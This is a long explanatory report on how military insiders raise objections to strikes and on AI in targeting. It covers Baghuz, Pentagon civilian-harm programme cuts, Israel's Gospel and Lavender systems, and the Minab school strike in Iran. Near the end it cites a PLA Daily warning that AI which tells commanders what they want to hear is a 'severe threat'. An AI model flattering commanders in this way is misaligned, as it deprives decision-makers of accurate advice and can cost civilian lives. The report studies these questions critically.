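Like Korsak, a task force lawyer and an operations officer suspected a violation. Tate obtained a copy of the task force's casualty report in which they had written that one might have taken place, but a copy from Central Command lacked that opinion. If Tate's account is right, someone had removed the objection from the version that senior commanders would rely on.

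Korsak and Tate pursued the matter inside the government for almost 32 months without getting an independent investigation of the strike. One came 16 days after the newspaper story. The story had such an effect partly because the two men had preserved evidence and put their objections in writing, which made it much easier for reporters to establish what had happened.

Tate lost his job. Korsak told the Senate committee's staff that he was putting himself "at great risk of military retaliation", according to The New York Times. There appears to be no public account of him being punished, though slow promotions and dull assignments are hard to detect from outside.

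### How the two routes work and where they stall

Any service member or Pentagon employee can complain to the inspector general's hotline. Staff decide whether to investigate the complaint, refer it to another office or close it. Investigators can demand documents and interview witnesses, but they cannot discipline a commander or stop an operation, and the department can reject their recommendations. The law lets the defense secretary block an inquiry into sensitive operations if he explains the decision to Congress.

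The first people to examine Korsak's complaint believed him, but the complaint stalled because they needed evidence that Central Command was slow to supply and a superior's signature to send a formal alert. An inspector general is more independent of field commanders than a staff lawyer is, but the office's evaluators still answer to superiors.

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act forbids anyone to stop a service member from lawfully communicating with a member of Congress or an inspector general, or to retaliate for it. Someone who suffers a reprisal can ask an inspector general to investigate and a military board to correct the damage to their record. These remedies come after the reprisal, so the protection is closer to compensation than prevention.

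Other laws cover civilians and intelligence employees. An intelligence employee with an urgent classified concern normally takes it to an inspector general first, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

The law does not allow anyone to send secrets to Congress by ordinary email. Korsak's message told the committee's staff that he had top secret material and much of it would need secure communications. He then depended on them to follow up. Congressional committees can demand briefings, hold hearings and withhold money, but they have no duty to investigate a particular complaint and cannot bring charges. A committee with a small staff and hundreds of other matters can stall an allegation by not responding.

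### The military's defence of its reviews

General Michael Garrett, the head of Army Forces Command, led the new review of Baghuz. He and a team of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. The executive summary, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), clears the ground commander. Garrett found that the commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area, had tried to limit the harm and had relied, through no fault of his own, on data that was not fully accurate.

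Garrett applied the correct legal test, which is whether the decision was reasonable given what the commander knew at the time. A strike can kill dozens of civilians without being a crime. Korsak had seen better video than the commander had, so he could have correctly identified what was on the ground and still been wrong about the commander's guilt.

The review partly vindicated Korsak on procedure. Garrett found that several levels of command had broken the rules on reporting civilian casualties. The initial assessment and a later investigation were late, and because nobody had formally closed the case, the military had left it out of its reports to Congress. But he found no malicious intent or concealment, and he agreed with the inspector general's office that the hotline complaint was "unsubstantiated". He wrote that some of its assertions were based on inaccurate or false information.

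Tate replied that this was "the standard government line" (Common Dreams, 2022). Human Rights Watch (2022) urged the Pentagon to publish the full review. Without it, outsiders cannot tell which of Korsak's assertions were false, or why a complaint that one team found extremely credible was later deemed unsubstantiated. Garrett had commanded the Army's forces under Central Command until ten days before the strike (Army Times, 2021). A reviewer without that connection would have been easier to trust, though the connection doesn't show that Garrett was wrong.

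An earlier investigation had recommended using high-definition video for similar strikes and coordinating with any allied drones nearby, and a Central Command spokesman told Schogol that the military had adopted both measures. They would have addressed the immediate cause of the disaster at Baghuz. But they came from the ordinary investigation that follows a report of civilian deaths, so it is unclear how much Korsak influenced them.

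Garrett disagreed that the military's way of investigating civilian casualties has an inherent conflict. At Baghuz, though, the unit that had ordered the strike also carried out the first assessment, and it counted only a few civilian dead. A reason for this arrangement is that the unit has the records and understands the circumstances, but it also has the most to lose from a higher count.

### The civilian-harm programme of 2022

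Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian casualties in January 2022, and the Pentagon issued it that August. The plan drew on nine studies going back to 2013, so it was not a response to the Baghuz and Kabul strikes alone. It listed 133 actions under 11 objectives and created the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. At its height, the programme had just under 200 people and cost about $80 million a year, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained staff, collected lessons and helped the regional commands.

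Some of the staff studied where civilians lived and how they moved. Others worked in "red teams", whose job was to challenge a plan and the assumptions behind it, including the identification of the target. Central Command included both kinds of analyst in targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, a series of strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen.

A red team had the job of raising objections before a strike, which might have helped in Kabul. Its members could argue against the strike, but the commander still decided. The programme also did little for someone in Korsak's position, who had trouble getting superiors to act on a report after the strike. To address that problem, the plan relied on clearer reporting rules and a common database of civilian harm.

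The Pentagon was slow to carry out the plan even while its leaders supported it. The steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, and 14 organisations had trouble hiring and training qualified people. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives, according to the inspector general, but it had fully completed none of them by the end of that fiscal year.

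### How the programme shrank

ProPublica reports that early in 2025 Hegseth gave the top commanders three options for cutting the programme: cut 65 percent of the staff and keep operating, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish it. Nine commanders chose the mildest cut. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three and asked to keep the whole programme.

Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Its leaders also argued that the programme made their forces more lethal, an argument suited to a secretary who had made lethality his priority. The Joint Staff also supported the programme, but the Army's leadership called it redundant and asked for its repeal. The Army was right that lawyers, analysts and commanders already had a duty to protect civilians, but they had the same duty in 2019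 and 2021.

In March 2025 officials told staff that the Pentagon's policy office for civilian harm and the centre would both close, Ismay and Khan report in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. Just Security points out that Hegseth could not abolish the centre or the requirement for a civilian-casualty policy by himself, because Congress had written both into law. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre.

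The centre shrank anyway, from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The Army stopped paying for the casualty database before its planned opening on 1 October. Central Command had said it needed at least nine specialists, but it had one left when the war on Iran began in February 2026. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a school in Minab.

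As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals to cut or abolish the programme, but officials had already acted on the decision they expected. One told the inspector general that his or her command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025, and another did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. This made the cuts unusually hard to oppose, because the commanders had already given their advice and there was no order for them to appeal.

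No one knows how many deaths the cuts caused. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a total that excludes people killed in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). ProPublica attributes all 153 deaths to the spring campaign in Yemen, and most of them to two strikes. Commanders had predicted more mistakes, but a full staff might also have missed the civilians in those two places. The centre planned to send people to help assess the harm in Yemen, but the campaign ended before they could go.

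The inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own legally required policy, and recommended a plan to fix this. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, disagreed that a plan was needed. Members of Congress led by Crow and Warren then wrote to Hegseth about the findings.

Meanwhile, in April, Colby had proposed partly reviving the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of the original number, and restoring people to every regional command. Nine commanders had chosen almost exactly this option more than a year earlier, and the commanders endorsed it again. One defence official told ProPublica that the programme would be "dead" without them. Their objection may therefore have changed the outcome, with help from the law and the outcry over deaths in Iran and Yemen.

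The Pentagon apparently had not announced by early December whether Hegseth had approved the revival. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that members of an international group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in September without an American delegation, although the United States had co-founded the effort.

The shrunken centre has turned to software for part of the work. The Intercept (2026) describes an AI assistant meant to speed up the centre's assessments. The centre has also built a layer of civilian information for the Maven Smart System, so that strike planners can see it on the same map as their targets. According to the Department of War, a trial of the assistant in an Army exercise cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97 percent. The department gave no error rate. The tools could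 help a small staff keep its maps current, but a red team also needs someone with the time and standing to dispute a target, and most of the people hired to do that have left.

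## Warnings about target lists in Gaza and Iran

The disputes over Kabul and Baghuz each concerned a single attack. In Gaza since 2023 and in Iran since February 2026, officers have had to approve hundreds of targets. An analyst who doubts one target has to pick it out from the rest, then get the attention of someone with hundreds more to approve. Israeli intelligence officers disagree about whether such doubts still reach the people who approve targets. In Iran, an American analyst noticed years before the strike that a building on the target list had changed, but US forces struck it and killed about 120 children.

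### What the Gospel and Lavender reportedly do

The Gospel is Israeli software that recommends tunnels, rockets and other infrastructure as targets. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* summarises a Washington Post investigation that drew on internal documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the system, most of them anonymous. Hundreds of algorithms search a mass of data that the army calls "the pool". For instance, they help soldiers spot small changes in the ground on satellite images that suggest a buried rocket launcher. Analysts review the recommendations, and senior officers decide which to add to the "target bank", the army's store of approved targets. A military source told the Post that this had cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

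Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had spent years filling that bank of targets before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Its analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. Once the war began, the air force quickly used up the targets in the bank, and the army turned to the Gospel for hundreds of new ones.

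In April 2024 +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these systems during the war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter in Hamas or Islamic Jihad, based on clues such as changing phones often. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90 percent were right, and then let units act on the list without asking why someone was on it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure it belonged to a man.

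The Israeli army rejects much of this criticism. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and has said analysts must examine each target independently.

| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel recommends targets and officers approve them | The army and the Post's sources | Confirmed |
| Lavender helps analysts identify militants | The army and +972's sources | Confirmed that the database exists, but the two sides dispute what it does |
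| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, about one in ten wrongly | Anonymous officers who spoke to +972 | Unconfirmed |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on a name | Anonymous officers who spoke to +972 | Unconfirmed, and contrary to the procedure the army describes |
| The army accepted 15 or more civilian deaths for one low-ranking fighter | +972's sources, and soldiers' testimony to the group Breaking the Silence | Reported separately by several outlets, while the army says its estimates comply with the law |

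Six officers with first-hand experience are a stronger source than one, particularly when their accounts agree. But outsiders can't question them, and some of what they described may have applied only to the first weeks of the war. The army has not released logs showing how long each target stayed on an analyst's screen, which would settle the question of review time.

The last claim in the table does not depend on AI. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for each senior militant. If commanders later accepted 15 for a junior one, they made that choice themselves, and the software only let them apply it to thousands of people.

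### The quarrel inside Unit 8200

Brigadier General Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in 2020 with a plan to rebuild it around AI. In a book on the subject, he had predicted that within five years AI could replace 80 percent of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. By October 2023, according to the Post, 60 percent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. The unit lost experts in Arabic to make room for them, and it dismissed officers who had criticised the adoption of AI. Former commanders worried privately about a "religious attitude" to the technology.

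The critics complained, among other things, that the software misunderstood Arabic slang and keywords. Hamas members often used "watermelon" to mean a bomb, for example, and the system struggled to separate those conversations from ones about fruit. An analyst who knew the dialect and the speakers might have told them apart, but not for thousands of calls a day, which is why the unit had wanted software.

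Others objected to how the results reached commanders. A former senior officer said intelligence reports often did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or from AI, and another doubted that whoever wrote the report knew. A commander reading such a report can't treat the AI's findings with extra caution. The report also leaves out the analysts' doubts, so a score that one analyst considered shaky looks the same as a finding that three people had confirmed.

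The most serious complaint concerned analysts' warnings to commanders. Unit 8200 had long let junior analysts bypass their immediate commanders and take concerns directly to senior officials. Few armies have a channel that reaches decision-makers so effectively. Some officers feared that reliance on AI had weakened this practice. "This was an AI factory," said one former military leader. Two former senior officers told the Post that the emphasis on technology had kept analysts from warning top commanders effectively, and that this was a key reason the 2023 attack surprised Israel.

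The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. It consists of recollections after a disaster, some from people who had disliked Sariel's reforms, and nobody has published a count of warnings before and after he took over. In the best-known case, reported by the New York Times in November 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200 warned in July 2023 that Hamas was rehearsing an attack like the one it later carried out, and a colonel dismissed her concerns. This case fits the claim less well, because she was able to raise the alarm and a human officer rejected it. Still, a unit with more Arabic specialists might have had more people to back her up.

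The army said claims that its use of AI endangers lives were "off the mark". It told the Post that compiling information more effectively makes targeting more accurate, and that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. Sariel resigned over the intelligence failures before the attack. Three of the Post's sources said the unit has since tried to recruit more Arabic speakers, including some to evaluate and criticise its AI systems. The critics had wanted much the same, which suggests that they, or the disaster, changed the army's mind about staffing.

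### How long a proper check takes

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 percent of them, it marked 3,700 people who were not fighters. The real number could differ a good deal even if the officers told the truth. If the army's sample contained 300 names, for example, sampling error would put the error rate anywhere from about 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

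These figures don't measure how many people Israel killed by mistake, because it did not bomb everyone on the list. They also leave out relatives and neighbours who died when the army attacked a suspect at home, whether or not it was right about the suspect. A 20-second check that a target was male would have done little to lower the figures, because it would have removed the women the software had marked but none of the men it had misjudged.

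The extra time needed to review each target for longer is easy to calculate for a campaign that produces 1,000 targets a day, about the pace of the first day in Iran.

| Time per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed, at eight hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |

A half-hour check takes 90 times the labour of a 20-second one, but it would give an analyst time to compare a recent image with an old one, search for the address and read the file. Sixty-three people is not a large number for a war on this scale. They could have spent half an hour on each name on Lavender's list and finished in about 37 days. If two people had to check each target independently, the army would need about 125 people.

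Jack Shanahan, Maven's first leader, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Even with enough reviewers, the approving officer would remain a bottleneck. If the 63 reviewers raised a doubt about one target in ten, the officer would receive 100 doubts a day, and spending ten minutes on each would take almost 17 hours. The officer would have to delegate, approve most of the doubted targets with little scrutiny, or slow the campaign. If doubted targets stayed on the list by default, some could be struck before the officer had considered the doubts. Taking them off until somebody cleared them would delay the strikes instead.

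These figures assume that all the work has to happen on the day of the attack, but the US had been preparing many of its targets in Iran for years. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list that the military has built up over decades and that US Central Command maintains. Ten analysts could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 old targets in 50 hours apiece, a little more than a working week. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the military added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the war, so reviewers had to divide their time between old and new entries.

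### The school on the list

The building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the rest of the compound and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website and had been active online for years.

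In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached a commander. At least one other intelligence database had the same problem, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

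Analysts reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). He asked which formal procedures let analysts report concerns about a target, and what happens to the target after they do. Kaine had to ask even though he sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The analyst may not have known that the note had no effect.

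More warnings came shortly before the war. Reed (2026) reports in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* that three sources told CNN senior military officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the platform the military uses to develop targets. Commanders went ahead anyway. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of CNN's sources said commanders did so for "expediency", rushing to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

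So commanders received a general warning about old intelligence, but not the doubt about this particular building. As CNN's sources describe them, the messages did not mention a school. Such an alert is easy to discount, especially if it appears beside a large share of the list. The public accounts do not include the number of targets that carried one. If most did, commanders could have checked hundreds of files, ignored the alerts, or struck only the targets with recent intelligence and left the others for later. Nothing made public explains why they did not take the last option.

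There should have been other chances to catch the mistake. Former military leaders told Albergotti that people normally review each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for software to compare old and new images if anything seems odd. But reviewers who saw only outdated information would have had little reason to ask. It is unclear whether Central Command used the optional step of target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Shanahan said a command that failed to verify its intelligence had no excuse.

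At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles began to hit the school. Just Security describes three impacts. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an inner prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

### How many people died

Published totals range from 156 to 182, and the number of children from 120 to 168.

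The highest death toll for the school strike in Iran comes from Iranian state media figures of 168 children and 14 teachers, cited in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. But Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* attributes to Iranian state media a total of 168 deaths, most of them children. The figure of 168 may originally have included everyone who died, and some reports may have mistaken it for the number of children and added the teachers again. American newspapers were reporting at least 175 deaths by 11 March, and a letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) repeated that total in July, including about 120 children.

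The more detailed counts are lower and close together. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. A United Nations fact-finding mission also put the toll at 156 or more. Its total of at least 178 civilians includes 22 killed in a separate strike in Lamerd.

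The best-supported toll is about 156 dead, including 120 or slightly more children. The prosecutor is an Iranian official with a reason to exaggerate, but his count is lower than the early figures and almost identical to the independent one.

### Whether AI played a part

Critics suspected within days that AI was involved, because the military had said so much about using it in the war. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hegseth's office had already referred similar questions to Central Command, which declined to comment.

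Evidence that has since come out points mainly to people and old databases. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the human system that gathers intelligence and compiles target lists. They say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed target that analysts had chosen long before. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether an AI model or other software had caused the error. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir had said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

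Other reports give AI a larger role. The Decoder repeats an earlier claim that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) mentions media reports that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but does not identify who reached that conclusion. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven. If so, the school's entry may have passed through Maven even though no algorithm had proposed the school as a target.

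No public evidence shows that AI chose the school, but it could have contributed by speeding up operations. When software lets planners prepare a strike in minutes, a week of re-checking seems like a serious delay, and each target the software adds gives the same reviewers more to check. That would fit CNN's account of commanders in a hurry. But commanders have skipped checks to save time in many wars without AI, and only the investigators' interviews could show why they rushed in this one.

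Defenders of the technology argue that more AI would have prevented the strike. Albergotti thinks a machine probably wouldn't have made this error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare each target with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

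This is a good idea, and inexpensive by military standards. But it would not by ithave solved the problem in Minab, because an analyst had already detected the change and the finding did not reach the target list. A better detector connected to the same separate tool would have produced more notes that no commander read. If the system had raised an alert in the targeting platform, commanders would still have had to act on it, and they had not acted on the alerts they already had.

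Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that, in his experience, civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions. He said AI that simply copies the military's existing tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask developers for features that would protect civilians, and so don't get them.

### An investigation in Central Command's hands

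Cohen reports that within a week the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit, and that these indicated the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said this stage almost always follows a notable strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

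The Pentagon instead opened a separate investigation under a general from outside Central Command, who reportedly submitted a first version in April. A US official told CNN that this investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it had been delayed since April because failures going back years needed further study. There was a good case for an independent inquiry, since DIA had supplied the outdated information and would have been reviewing its own work. But one of CNN's sources said the investigation and the third stage could have proceeded at the same time. Central Command also restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, which kept possible lessons from reaching commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran.

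DIA had a recent reason to avoid volunteering assessments. In 2025 it carried out a third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without an express request. The result, which reached the press, contradicted President Donald Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Hegseth later fired the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. One of CNN's sources said senior leaders did not want to repeat that episode, but nobody has shown that the dismissal kept DIA's analysts quiet about Minab.

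Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept (2026). The low number more likely reflects how little anyone was looking than how rarely the weapons harmed civilians, since Central Command had one civilian-harm specialist left. Lewis considers this neglect the greatest danger, because a military that does not check the effects of its strikes cannot tell whether AI is making them better or worse.

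In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime in Minab. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missile had not strayed from the naval base, but it did not conclude that the US knew it was attacking a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the State Department called the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, biased against America.

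The bypassed warnings did not save anyone, but they are important to that legal dispute because they may affect who is responsible. The Army's reviewer cleared the commander at Baghuz on the grounds that the commander had reasonably relied on faulty information. A commander warned that the information is years old and needs checking has a weaker claim to that defense.

Senators tried to force the Pentagon to hand over the report. A defence bill filed in June would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he submitted unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including the one on Minab, WOKV reports. In July Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would be withheld at least until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School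 Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg. O'Connor found that it was still unpublished on 26 November.

### Whether faster targeting spares civilians

Blaise Misztal, of the think tank Jewish Institute for National Security of America, gave the Post the main argument for speed. He said that the sooner Israel finds and destroys an enemy's weapons, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. He also considers technological superiority essential to a small country's safety. Cooper has made a related claim about Iran, saying that AI helped American leaders decide faster than the enemy could react.

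The argument is most convincing for a mobile rocket launcher. A crew can fire at a city and drive off within minutes, so an extra hour of checking may lead to more civilian deaths than it prevents. Better data can also make each strike more precise, as the Israeli army maintains.

But greater precision per strike does not guarantee fewer mistakes overall. Suppose software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 10 to 5 percent, but also lets an air force carry out three times as many. Instead of ten mistakes in 100 strikes, it would make 15 in 300. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Post that the situation in Gaza was worse, because Israel had combined faster targeting with a greater tolerance for civilian deaths, and there were also doubts about accuracy.

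The two wars have not been short either. Israel fought in Gaza for about two years before the ceasefire of October 2025. American forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month, and in July, according to Axios, Cooper told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. This undermines the expectation that destroying targets quickly will produce a quick victory, though it does not disprove Misztal's argument, because slower campaigns might have lasted even longer. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused destroying targets quickly with winning quickly.

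The need for speed also varies by target, and it was low for the naval compound in Minab, which had been there for well over a decade. The commanders who wanted to hit it had some say in when the war would start. An analyst with half an hour, a recent satellite image and an internet connection would probably have found the school.

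## Speaking publicly, leaking, refusing and resigning

The warnings about old intelligence on Iran stayed inside the military until after the school in Minab was hit. An insider whose objection gets no result internally can still make it public or leak it, or can refuse the work or resign. American law treats these options very differently. A senior officer may face no consequences for a careful speech, while someone who gives secrets to a reporter can spend years in prison.

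| Route | What the law allows | What it forbids or leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or article | Personal views on unclassified matters, often after a security review | An officer's contemptuous words about the president or defense secretary |
| Resignation | A contractor can leave at any time, but an officer needs permission | Revealing secrets afterwards |
| Refusal | Disobeying an unlawful order, or seeking discharge as an objector to all war | Refusing a lawful order because of one weapon or one war |
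| Disclosure to the press | Unclassified information, with limited protection against reprisal | Classified information, whatever the motive |

Service members face tighter limits on speech than civilians do. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged Black soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam.

### Admiral Bradley's "reality check"

Admiral Frank Bradley heads US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's elite raiding units. During a panel at a special forces conference in Tampa, Florida, on 19 May 2026, a moderator asked him about using AI to find targets and called it a "holy grail" (White and Schogol, 2026, *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’*).

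Bradley agreed that AI was making his forces more efficient, but added, "We also have to have a reality check." Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* quotes him as saying that "very few, if any" of the systems now on the battlefield "are actually using true AI at the edge", meaning on the weapon or drone itself. He thought such AI was possible, but said that a commander who uses lethal force must be confident that it will stay within the law of war, and that machines "can't be held accountable". He said weapons would keep changing, but "there will always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence".

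Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* contrasts these remarks with Hegseth's drive to adopt AI quickly, but the two men had said nearly the same thing about the human role. Three weeks earlier, Hegseth had told senators, "There is a human in the loop on decisions that are made", according to the hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). He dismissed the suggestion that AI might act without one as "a classic Anthropic talking point". *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump had also told Time magazine that he wouldn't let AI make lethal decisions.

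Bradley went further than Hegseth, who described current practice, by saying that a human would "always" be in the loop. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains no such promise. But Bradley also told the Tampa audience that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided that people were confident it would deliver violence only where they intended. This makes it somewhat unclear what the human in the loop would decide.

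Bradley and Hegseth differ more clearly on testing. Bradley said that trials and standards would remain critical. Hegseth has listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department is "blowing up", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, and has set up a team with authority to waive some requirements. In an AI strategy issued in January, the Pentagon promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI, Defense One (2026) reported. But Bradley did not name Hegseth or criticise any particular decision, and the difference is one of emphasis. Nor was he speaking as an opponent of the technology, since in April he had told senators that his command was integrating AI and autonomy "at every level", according to Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026).

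The remarks had no visible effect on policy. Asked about them, an anonymous Pentagon official told Associated Press that the department was building "functional battlefield tools" to help troops find targets and strike them faster. Seventeen days after the panel, the White House ordered the rewrite of the autonomous weapons directive. On 10 June a Senate committee approved rules emphasising human judgment, but the Arms Control Association traces most of that language to two senators, and in the same text the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. There appears to be no public report that Bradley suffered for what he said. He could probably speak so freely because he was mostly repeating what his superiors said they were already doing.

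### What Chinese officers can publish

Officers can develop their doubts at greater length in articles. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers and machine gunners agreed about where the enemy was, he authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He concludes that people should keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude. His own story complicates this conclusion because the mistake was human, and he concedes that software that flagged contradictions might have prevented it.

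Chinese military authors have published many similar doubts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of them, and most of the other authors were defence engineers or academics. Many had misgivings about using AI that was not trustworthy enough. They feared that it could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or fire on their own side, and that the PLA's testing was too weak to catch such faults. Bresnick does not claim that these authors influenced policy, and he warns that censorship and self-censorship may have removed the sharpest criticism.

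In January 2025, PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Rong and Hu both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They argued that AGI could reduce miscalculation but also make leaders overconfident, and that its advantage in attack could reward whoever struck first. They asked whether people could "truly control" something more capable than themselves, and whether it could be given the authority to fire. Without that authority, they noted, it would deter an enemy much less. The article's translator found no follow-up in the Chinese military press.

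In June 2026, PLA Daily warned that AI that tells commanders what they want to hear is a "severe threat", according to Liu in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Such a system could confirm a plan the commander had already chosen and leave out the alternatives.

Very little of what PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, publishes about keeping human commanders in charge of AI counts as dissent. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles for phrases that reserve the final decision for a human commander. The number of articles using them rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share making this point rose only from just under 5 to about 6 percent. Nothing appears in the newspaper without official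 authorisation, so these counts reflect the institution's position, not what officers privately think. China's defence ministry took the same position in March 2026, when its spokesman said military AI should be human-led, according to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026).

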